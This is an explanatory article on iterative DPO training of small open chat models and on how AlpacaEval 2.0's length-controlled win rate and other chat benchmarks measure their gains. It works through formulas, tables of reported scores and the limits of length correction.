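# Open iterative DPO models under length-controlled and independent chat evaluation

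## Iterative DPO models and the chat evaluations used to rank them

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In 2024 several teams applied it in repeated rounds to small open chat models, with seven or eight billion parameters and weights that anyone could download. They reported large gains on automated chat evaluations, especially AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 estimates which of two answers to the same request is better. One automatic grader ranked answers during training, and another graded the finished model. Far stronger models have since overtaken these, but automatic graders are still used in both roles. *FairJudge* (2026) describes language-model judges as a practical tool for both evaluation and preference-based training.

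### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A chat model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and preference training shifts those probabilities using comparisons between answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, on human comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the chat model's average score, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

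Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that this penalised problem has an exact solution on paper. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the chat model's own probabilities, so the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning both drop out. What remains is a single loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\bigr),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

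Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of $N$ training examples, each made of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The corresponding probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before training, is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model constrains the model in training, and a small $\beta$ permits large departures.

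Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on every pair is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx 0.69$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training makes the preferred answer $e^5$ (about 148) times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected answer $e^5$ times less likely. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then 1, and the loss on that pair falls to 0.31. The pair's weight in the next update also drops from 0.5 to 0.27, while pairs that the model still orders wrongly have a weight above 0.5.

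DPO training makes a model more likely to produce whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, whether that is accuracy or word count. The formula has no term for quality, so the result depends heavily on who or what chooses the preferred answers.

### The iterative loop and three models built with it

In single-round DPO the pairs are fixed in advance, and often other models wrote the answers. As training moves the model away from its starting point, those answers resemble its own less and less. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, argue that no finite set of old answers can cover the ground the model moves into. Iterative DPO deals with this by collecting new pairs from the current model. Snorkel AI, an American data company, released one of the simplest versions in January 2024. One round runs as follows:

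1. The current model, at first Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, writes five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of some 64,000 prompts.
2. PairRM, a small reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, ranks the five answers.
3. The top answer becomes $y_w$ and the bottom answer $y_l$. The middle three go unused.
4. DPO updates the model on these pairs.
5. The updated model starts the next round, on a fresh third of the prompts.

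Snorkel AI produced its model through three such rounds. It used only the prompts from UltraFeedback, not the dataset's answers from other models or GPT-4's ratings of them, so all the preference information came from PairRM. PairRM compares answers two at a time, scores how much better one is than the other, and ranks the five candidates by their average scores.

In May 2024, Dong and colleagues at Salesforce and the University of Illinois followed with the RLHFlow model, for which they trained their own reward model. In June, *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presented Storm-7B, whose training adds a length penalty to the loss from the second round on.

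| Model | Base model | Reward model | Prompt source | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel model | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | UltraFeedback | 3 |
| RLHFlow model | The team's own fine-tune of Llama-3-8B | The team's own, built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60,000 prompts from six open collections, UltraFeedback among them | 3 |
| Storm-7B | openchat-3.5-0106 | Starling-RM-34B | Nectar, without prompts that overlap AlpacaEval | 3 |

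The recipes differ in ways the table does not show. Storm-7B's first round amounts to single-round DPO, because it uses the two top-ranked answers already in the Nectar dataset for each prompt; only the later rounds use answers the model generated itself. Dong and colleagues keep their initial fine-tuned model as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ throughout, whereas Liu and colleagues update theirs each round to the latest version of the model.

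Whether the reference model is fixed or updated between rounds affects how far a model can move from its starting point. For a reward $r$, the exact solution to the objective behind DPO is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If each round reached this solution and the reward never changed, every round with a fixed reference would have the same target. With an updated reference, three rounds would give a model proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{3r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is equivalent to one round with $\beta$ divided by three. Real training falls short of this ideal, but updating the reference still allows more movement towards responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

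SPPO, a rival method, is a useful comparison because it changes little except the loss. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) used Snorkel AI's base model, prompts, three-way split and reward model, again with five answers per prompt. Let $a$ be the $\beta\log$ term for the preferred answer in the DPO formula, and $b$ the term for the rejected answer. DPO's loss depends only on the gap $a-b$, while SPPO's loss, for a single pair whose verdict is certain, is $(a-\tfrac12)^2+(b+\tfrac12)^2$, which sets a separate target for each answer.

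A model with $a=\tfrac12$ and $b=-\tfrac12$ and another with $a=-1$ and $b=-2$ both have a gap of 1 and the same DPO loss, although in the second even the preferred answer has become less likely than before. SPPO's loss is 0 for the first model and 4.5 for the second. In their actual runs, Wu and colleagues used PairRM's estimated win rates rather than treating its verdicts as certain. They also trained their own iterative DPO model under matching settings. They chose the hyperparameters for both methods by PairRM's verdicts on held-out prompts, so PairRM influenced the selection of the models as well as their training.

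### Four chat evaluations

AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 single-turn instructions chosen to represent what people typed into an early web demo. Most are short, with a mean of 165 characters according to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. The tested model answers each instruction, and a judge compares the answer with a stored reference answer by GPT-4 Preview, OpenAI's model of November 2023, also known as GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also GPT-4 Preview, sees the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the raw win rate as the average of these probabilities times 100. A score of 50 therefore means that GPT-4 Preview, as judge, rates the tested model's answers as equal to its own on average. The leaderboard also reports a length-controlled (LC)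 win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the score would be if the two models' answers were equally long.

A full AlpacaEval run costs less than ten dollars and takes a few minutes, so it appealed to small teams that needed to compare many versions of a model. The maintainers recommend it for that purpose in their documentation, but advise against using it to decide whether to release a model. They caution that the instructions may not represent advanced use and that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

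Arena-Hard has harder questions. To select them, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, along with topics of low average quality, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

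The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo by default, first writes its own solution to the prompt. It then compares the tested model's answer with one by GPT-4-0314, an older GPT-4, and rates its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the answers swapped, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model. The final score is a win rate against GPT-4-0314, so a 50 on Arena-Hard means parity with a different model, on different questions, than a 50 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

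MT-Bench grades a model's answers without comparing them to another model's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average over both turns. Zheng and colleagues note that absolute marks are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. This matters when comparing scores across papers, because Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 Preview as the judge instead of the original GPT-4.

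Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, and the site reveals the names only afterwards. A rating system like the one used in chess converts the votes into one number per model. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of direct contests. Dubois and colleagues treat these ratings as a "silver standard", since human voters too may respond to surface features. Live votes are also too expensive and slow for routine development.

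The main argument for replacing human raters with automatic judges is that the judges usually agree with people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as people matched one another. That figure is an average over many answers from many models, so agreement may be lower for a model trained over three rounds to score well with a similar grader.

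### Sampling error

Each of these scores comes from a limited number of prompts. If every verdict is a plain win or loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a 30% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/805}\approx 0.016$, or 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 27% to 33%. For a 20% win rate on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points. The formula agrees with the standard errors in AlpacaEval's documentation, which lists 1.6 points for a model with a 71.8% win rate on the first version of the test.

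AlpacaEval 2.0 averages probabilities instead of wins and losses, which can only reduce the spread for a given average, so 1.6 points is an upper limit. The 1,000 judgments on Arena-Hard are not independent, because each prompt supplies two of them.

A comparison between two models includes the errors in both scores. If those errors were independent, two models near 30% on AlpacaEval would need to differ by about 4.5 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 95% level. Both models answer the same prompts, so part of the error cancels and the required gap is probably smaller. A difference of one or two points between training rounds or competing loss functions is still weak evidence. The headline gains are much larger, with the Snorkel model's raw win rate about twice its base model's.

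MT-Bench separates models least well. Li and colleagues computed confidence intervals for 20 well-known models and found that the intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard and 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control, but only 22.6% on MT-Bench.

Sampling error covers only the variation due to the choice of prompts. Dong and colleagues report that a different configuration of the GPT-4 judge changed the RLHFlow model's LC win rate by about six points, more than three times the standard error. Adding prompts would also not average out a preference that the judge applies to all of them.

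### Length, prompt overlap and judge taste

The most obvious reason a model might score highly without giving better answers is that its answers are longer. Snorkel AI raised this possibility on its model's release page, saying that GPT-4 Turbo favours longer responses, that PairRM may do the same, and that the model's responses had grown longer over the rounds of DPO. Humans also tend to prefer longer answers, so it is hard to say how much of this preference is error. AlpacaEval's maintainers collected four human verdicts on each of about 650 answer pairs. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human. GPT-4 does not favour every kind of padding. When Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 list-style answers by adding a reworded copy of the list, GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 8.7% of cases, compared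 with 91.3% for GPT-3.5.

Prompt overlap, where the training set contains test prompts or close paraphrases of them, would also inflate a score. In recipes where the model writes its own answers, the training data contain no reference answers to memorise, so the benefit would have to come from tuning the model's responses to those particular prompts. Liu and colleagues searched Nectar for overlaps with AlpacaEval and removed them. Snorkel AI's release page describes no such filter.

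The judge may also favor features unrelated to length or substance, such as bold text, lists, or prose that resembles its own. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, though they had too little data to establish a bias. Dong and colleagues observed that their model used more bullet points, bold text and numbered lists after iterative training, and they named the clearer structure as a key factor in its improved win rate. Whether this formatting is an improvement depends on whether readers would also prefer it.

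A training loop can turn even a slight bias of this sort into a large effect, because it selects extremes and then repeats the selection. Dong and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 2,000 prompts and measured the correlation between an answer's length and its reward. The average was 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier open one. If rewards and lengths follow normal distributions, the best and worst of eight answers differ in reward by an average of 2.85 standard deviations. The preferred answer would then be longer than the rejected one by an average of 0.17 standard deviations under their reward model and 0.54 under UltraRM-13B. DPO trains on some 20,000 pairs with this bias. The next round starts from the updated model, which writes somewhat longer answers, and the reward model again scores the longer ones higher on average.

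Whether the drift raises the final score depends on whether the judge shares the reward model's biases. If it does, those biases are rewarded in both training and evaluation, and the resulting score looks the same as one earned by better answers. A quirk that only the reward model favors would not help on AlpacaEval and might lower the score, so the evaluation would expose it.

The three models' reward models differ in how much their training data relied on GPT-4, the judge. PairRM was trained on human preference data, according to Wu and colleagues, so any preferences it shares with GPT-4 may be ones that people commonly hold. The RLHFlow reward model was trained on about 850,000 comparisons, and the team reports that GPT-4 labelled about 62% of them. Starling-RM-34B, which ranked the answers for Storm-7B, was trained on Nectar, a dataset ranked by GPT-4.

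## How length-controlled win rates are computed and what they leave in

Longer answers can raise a score without being better, and length is easier to measure than any other influence of this kind. In March 2024 AlpacaEval's maintainers made the length-controlled (LC) win rate the leaderboard's default score, and Dubois and colleagues published the method a month later. The LC win rate uses the judge's verdicts on the model's actual answers to predict what the win rate would be if those answers were as long as the baseline's.

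*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on AI feedback with training on human feedback, had already corrected human verdicts for length with a simpler method. It uses logistic regression to predict the verdict from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then takes the predicted win rate at a ratio of 1, when the lengths are equal. AlpacaEval's regression also includes terms for the model and the prompt.

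### The regression

For a tested model $m$ and a prompt $x$, Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer as

$$P_m(x)=\sigma\Bigl(\alpha_m+\lambda_m\tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s_m}+\psi_m\gamma_x\Bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss. The first term, $\alpha_m$, represents the model's quality relative to the reference model, with negative values for a weaker model.

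The second term accounts for length. $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, $s_m$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\lambda_m$ sets how strongly length affects the verdict. The function $\tanh$ is steep near zero and levels off at 1, or at −1 for shorter answers, so each extra paragraph has less effect than the one before.

The third term accounts for prompt difficulty. $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the prompt is for the reference model, and $\psi_m$ measures how much this difficulty changes the tested model's chance of winning.

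To get the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the second term, and average over the 805 prompts:

$$\text{LC win rate}=\frac{100}{805}\sum_{x}\sigma(\alpha_m+\psi_m\gamma_x)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha_m=-0.6$, $\lambda_m=0.8$, the standardised length difference $\Delta_x/s_m$ is 1, and the prompt term is zero. Since $\tanh(1)\approx 0.76$, the length term contributes 0.61 and the sum is 0.01, which gives a raw predicted win rate of about 50% against GPT-4 Preview. Removing the length term leaves a sum of −0.6 and a corrected win rate of 35%. Doubling the length difference would raise the raw prediction only to 54%, and tripling it to 55%.

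The correction also raises the scores of models with short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, compared with the reference's 2,049. The correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. When a base model writes briefly and its DPO-trained version writes at length, the correction can therefore narrow the gap by raising the base model's score and lowering the DPO version's.

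Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty values $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other three coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the existing scores. The estimate of $\lambda_m$ depends on whether the model wins more often on prompts where its answer is much longer than the reference than on prompts where its answer is about as long or shorter.

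A developer could exploit this by cutting most answers down to a few characters and leaving intact only the strong ones that are about as long as the reference. The truncated answers lose, the regression attributes the losses to their shortness, and the predicted win rate at equal length rises sharply. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the LC win rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of $\lambda_m$ so that the regression explains results by quality first. This reduced the LC win rate to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw win rate.

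### Validation against human votes and verbosity prompts

Dubois and colleagues tested whether the correction brings AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena. For the 38 models on both leaderboards, it raised the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, this means the typical disagreement falls from about four places to about two. The evidence for an improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). The models also differ widely in strength, so a high correlation across all of them is weak evidence about the order of two similar 7B models.

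Two simpler corrections had slightly lower correlations than the LC win rate. One averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. Its correlation was 0.95, but the truncation trick raised its score by 40.8 points. The other divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Its correlation was 0.96, and it was harder to cheat than the LC win rate, with the trick raising its score by 3.6 points.

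In a second test, Dubois and colleagues told six models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates under each instruction in percent and the gap between them in percentage points.

| Model | Raw, concise → detailed | Raw gap | LC, concise → detailed | LC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 → 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 → 23.2 | 0.2 |
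| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 → 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 → 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 → 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 → 6.8 | 2.3 |

Dubois and colleagues summarise this as a fall in relative variation from 25% to 10%, while AlpacaEval's documentation gives 21% and 6%. The effect varies by model. The gap shrinks from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Preview and almost disappears for Mixtral, but it only shrinks from 15 points to 12 for Claude 2.1, and it widens by about a point for the two weakest models. Some of the remaining gap may be real, because a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

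*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, found similar variation in a small open model. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, and its LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as they varied the limits. That difference is about as large as the one between the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral Medium, a commercial model.

The paper argues that many prompts have no correct answer length. For example, a question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could be answered in a few sentences or several pages. The paper therefore adds a word limit to each prompt and counts any answer over the limit as a loss. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of AlpacaEval prompts, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceeded it on 7%.

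### What the regression cannot separate

The regression treats length and quality as separate terms. Each model has one value of $\lambda_m$ for all prompts, so an extra paragraph gets the same credit in an answer about a capital city as in a travel itinerary.

Response lengths are not random, so $\lambda_m$ also absorbs the effects of whatever tends to go with length. If a model writes more on subjects it handles well, good content inflates $\lambda_m$ and the correction removes wins the model earned. If it rambles on prompts it answers badly, $\lambda_m$ is too small and some of the length bias stays in the score. The prompt term $\gamma_x$ helps only partly, because it measures difficulty for the reference model.

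Length control can remove credit for real improvements as well as for padding, even if the length effect is estimated perfectly. If DPO teaches a model to include a missing step or a worked example, its answers become both better and longer, and the correction for length can cancel some or all of the measured gain.

Human verdicts have the same ambiguity. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared pairs of outputs in which the one designed to be better was nearly always longer, and they preferred it 70.3% of the time. When the researchers regenerated the outputs so that the one designed to be better was shorter, the figure fell to 43.7%. The average of the two is 57%, so about a third of the original advantage over 50% remained after balancing for length. *JudgmentBench* cautions against treating the other two thirds as bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and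 rewriting to a word target may change the quality.

The estimate also becomes less reliable when a model's answers are nearly all longer than the reference's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that estimating the effect of length requires both short and long answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval does not check whether it has both. If every answer is two or three standard deviations longer than the reference, $\tanh$ is close to 1 on every prompt, and the data determine only the sum $\alpha_m+\lambda_m$. The penalty on $\lambda_m$ then shifts most of that sum into $\alpha_m$, and the corrected score stays close to the raw one. If a few prompts have smaller length differences, the correction depends on those few and could err in either direction.

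The researchers suspected this problem in one of their own results. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a stronger model's answers made its answers 1,883 characters longer on average and raised its LC win rate by 7.0 points. That gain seemed too large compared with the model's results on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers, but the researchers did not investigate further. Another of their training runs lengthened the answers by about 10,000 characters, and the LC win rate still rose by 1.9 points.

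Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner test in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* by varying the length of a single model's answers. They had GPT-4 Preview answer the AlpacaEval prompts within five different word ranges and compared these answers with its standard ones, which average 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate (%) | LC win rate (%) |
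|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

Over the first four rows, the raw win rate rises by 50 points and the LC win rate by only 10, so the correction removes most of the effect of length. In the last row, the raw win rate drops by 4 points and the LC win rate by 18. The longest answers may be worse, but the judge's verdicts changed far less than the corrected score, which suggests that the regression is extrapolating badly.

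Iterative DPO models are less extreme in length on average. He, Yuan and Gu (2024) repeated iterative DPO with Snorkel AI's base model and data in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. After three rounds, the answers averaged 2,736 characters, a third more than the reference answers. The model probably still matches the reference's length or is shorter on a fair number of prompts, so the regression has some basis for its estimate.

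The correction does not adjust for formatting. If the judge scores answers with bold text or lists higher, that advantage stays in $\alpha_m$ and counts as quality, except where it varies with length. AlpacaEval's maintainers found that the judge in the test's first version preferred an answer with a list over one without in 69% of cases, compared with 61% for human raters. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could control for other features in the same way as length. Chatbot Arena's style control does this for formatting.

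Regression-based length control is still in use. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports scores on Arena-Hard-v2, which has a built-in length term.

### Matching answers by length

Another way to control for length is to compare answers of similar length, rather than predict verdicts on equal-length answers. Hu and colleagues developed a test of this kind, AdapAlpaca, from a theory of why judges prefer longer answers. They assume that the quality a judge perceives in an answer is proportional to the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length. They measure it as conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the prompt is known.

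To test this, they altered GPT-4 Preview's answers and compared them with its ordinary ones. Repeating an answer three times added length without information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Biased, illogical or toxic answers with about the same entropy as the originals also lost. Asking for more detail raised the entropy and the win rate. So GPT-4 as a judge seems to reward added material more than length alone, although the experiments do not show that the two parts are additive. Weaker judges are easier to fool. With Llama-3-8B as judge, the repeated answers did much better.

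AdapAlpaca uses the five sets of answers in the table above as references. It compares each tested answer with the GPT-4 Preview answer from the same word range, so it compares a 450-word answer with a reference of 400 to 600 words.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 raters with experience of language models, five of whom judged each portion of the data. With the standard references, the raters' verdicts were close to the raw win rates and often far from the LC ones. For GPT-4 Preview's concise answers, the human win rate was 10.8%, the raw win rate 16.0% and the LC win rate 35.2%. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence against the LC win rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the LC win rate estimates how raters would judge answers of equal length, which they did not see here. Their verdicts with length-matched references are a better test. Each cell below gives the LC win rate,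 then the human win rate at matched length, in percent.

| Instruction to the model | GPT-4 Preview | Llama-3-70B | Qwen1.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 35.2 / 29.6 | 25.7 / 7.2 | 31.0 / 8.6 |
| Be detailed | 54.1 / 56.0 | 38.6 / 42.0 | 38.5 / 40.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 49.4 / 58.9 | 42.6 / 51.6 | 40.6 / 43.2 |

The LC win rate is higher than the human figure for concise answers in all three models and lower for the other two kinds, which suggests that it overcorrects for length. The bottom row matters most for judging DPO. With the instruction in that row, GPT-4 Preview's LC win rate was 49.4%, no better than its 50% without an instruction. Raters still preferred its answers at matched length, so the correction seems to have removed a real improvement.

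The top row is weaker evidence because the shortest references average 146 words, and a concise answer may be much shorter. To equalise length, the LC win rate estimates the result as if the model's answer were as long as the reference, while AdapAlpaca changes the reference to match the length of the model's answer.

GPT-4's verdicts in AdapAlpaca were within 1.2 points of the human raters' in all nine cases, even though GPT-4 and people disagree on many individual pairs.

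### Tülu 2 with and without DPO

Hu and colleagues then used AdapAlpaca to ask how much of the gain from DPO is due to length. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open chat models available in three sizes, each with and without single-round DPO. DPO made the answers about 40% longer at each size. The win rates are in percent and the gains in percentage points.

| Size | Average words | AlpacaEval win rate | Gain | AdapAlpaca win rate | Gain |
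|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60 → 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84 → 9.04 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35 → 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07 → 13.17 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34 → 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94 → 17.90 | 6.96 |

DPO still helps at matched length. In percentage points, 68% of the gain remains at 7B, 79% at 13B and 84% at 70B. These shares depend on the unit of measurement, because a one-point gain is a larger relative change when the win rate is near zero. DPO multiplied the odds of winning (wins per loss) by 2.3 to 2.7 on AlpacaEval and by 1.6 to 1.8 on AdapAlpaca. In log-odds, which the LC regression uses, a little over half of the gain remains for the two smaller models and two thirds for the largest.

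The gain shrinks by about 1.4 to 1.5 points at every model size. Sampling error could explain a reduction that small in any one model, but the gain shrinks in all three.

The matching is also coarse at the lengths these models write. A 190-word answer is compared with references that average 146 words, while a 210-word answer is compared with references that average 355. When DPO lengthens an answer past the 200-word boundary, the answer is compared with a longer and probably stronger reference, so AdapAlpaca may understate part of the gain. Within a length range, the longer answer keeps any advantage its length gives it, so AdapAlpaca may overstate the gain there.

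Length matters more for iterative DPO: in the three-round run by He and colleagues, the answers grew by 63%.

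## Reported AlpacaEval 2.0 gains, raw and length-controlled

In 2024 several teams published both raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for their iterative models, usually with the average answer length. The table compares these figures with those of each team's starting model. It also includes two models that Wu and colleagues trained with SPPO, which uses the same loop with a different loss. GPT-4 Preview's reference answers average 2,049 characters.

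| Trained model | Starting model | Raw win rate (%) | LC win rate (%) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel model | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 14.72 → 30.22 | 17.11 → 26.39 | 1,676 → 2,736 |
| SPPO, round 3 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 14.72 → 31.02 | 17.11 → 28.53 | 1,676 → 2,163 |
| SPPO, round 3 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.57 → 39.85 | 22.92 → 38.77 | 1,899 → 2,066 |
| Storm-7B | openchat-3.5-0106 | 12.4 → 50.3 | 17.7 → 50.5 | 1,376 → 2,045 |
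| RLHFlow model | The team's own fine-tune of Llama-3-8B | 45.4 after training | 37.2 after training | not reported |

Every model with a complete row gained more than nine points on both the raw and length-controlled scores, well beyond sampling error. The answers of all four also got longer. The Snorkel model's ended about a third longer than the reference, while the other three models' ended within 6% of the reference length.

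Dong and colleagues measured both of the RLHFlow model's scores in the table with the same judge configuration. The raw score is 8.2 points higher than the LC score, the widest gap in the table, so the model's answers are probably much longer than the reference answers. The team's main results use a different configuration, and in those the LC win rate rises from 10.2% for the starting model to 31.3%.

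Storm-7B is the best evidence in the table that a model can improve greatly without ever longer answers. Liu and colleagues report that after the first round, it had a raw win rate of 30.5%, an LC win rate of 29.4% and an average length of 2,058 characters. The next two rounds, with the length penalty, added 19.8 raw points and 21.1 LC points, while the average length fell by 13 characters. All the growth in length therefore came in the first round and cannot explain the later gains.

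Storm-7B's parity with GPT-4 Preview could reflect preferences that its reward model shares with the judge, because Starling-RM-34B learned from rankings by GPT-4. The parity is also limited to AlpacaEval's prompts. On Arena-Hard's harder prompts, Storm-7B wins only 20.7% of comparisons with an older GPT-4.

### The Snorkel model's gain and the role of length

The Snorkel model gained 15.50 points over its base model on the raw score and 9.28 on the LC score. It is tempting to conclude that length accounts for the missing 6.22 points, or 40% of the gain. Rearranging the four scores shows why this is too simple:

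$$(30.22-14.72)-(26.39-17.11)=(30.22-26.39)+(17.11-14.72)=3.83+2.39$$

Length control lowers the Snorkel model's score by 3.83 points, because its answers are longer than the reference answers from GPT-4 Preview. It also reduces the gain by raising the base model's score 2.39 points, because the base model's answers are shorter than the reference. This second adjustment estimates how much the base model would have gained by writing at the reference length, based on how length affected its own win rate, so it is not direct evidence of how the Snorkel model won its comparisons.

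Storm-7B's raw gain of 37.9 points exceeds its length-controlled gain of 32.8 by 5.1. Length control raised the base model's score by 5.3 points, which accounts for the whole difference. It raised the score of the trained model, which writes at almost exactly the reference length, by 0.2.

This calculation can give a negative share. Wu and colleagues trained their own iterative DPO model from the same Mistral base. After one round, it had gained 5.72 raw points and 6.70 LC points, so the "share due to length" would be −17%, although the answers had become slightly longer. At 1,723 characters, they were still shorter than the reference answers, and the length correction raised the trained model's score more than the base model's.

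The correction also varies between models that write responses of similar length. In the leaderboard figures of Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4-0314 averages 1,371 characters, and length control raises its win rate by 13.2 points, from 22.1% to 35.3%. Openchat, the base model of Storm-7B, averages 1,376 characters and gains only 5.3 points. This is partly because a given change in log-odds moves a low win rate by fewer points. With the same change in log-odds as GPT-4-0314, openchat would have gained about 9 points. The remaining difference comes mainly from the two models' different length coefficients.

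Length is easier to isolate when two models differ in little else. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of SPPO on Mistral, one using two sampled answers to estimate how often a given answer would win and the other using five. After three rounds, their LC win rates were nearly identical, at 28.26% and 28.53%. The five-answer version wrote about 200 characters more and had a raw win rate of 31.02%, compared with 28.22%. The 2.8-point difference could be partly chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if the extra text raised the judge's ratings without making the answers better.

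A safer reading of the Snorkel figures is that 9.3 points is the estimated gain at the reference length, including any credit for formatting.

### Snorkel AI's place on the leaderboard

Snorkel AI released its model in January 2024, before AlpacaEval had a length correction. The model's raw win rate of 30.22% put it third on the leaderboard. A second entry used best-of-16 selection and reached 34.86%, ranking behind only GPT-4 Turbo. For this entry, the model generated sixteen answers to each prompt, and PairRM, which had also been the reward model in training, picked the one to submit.

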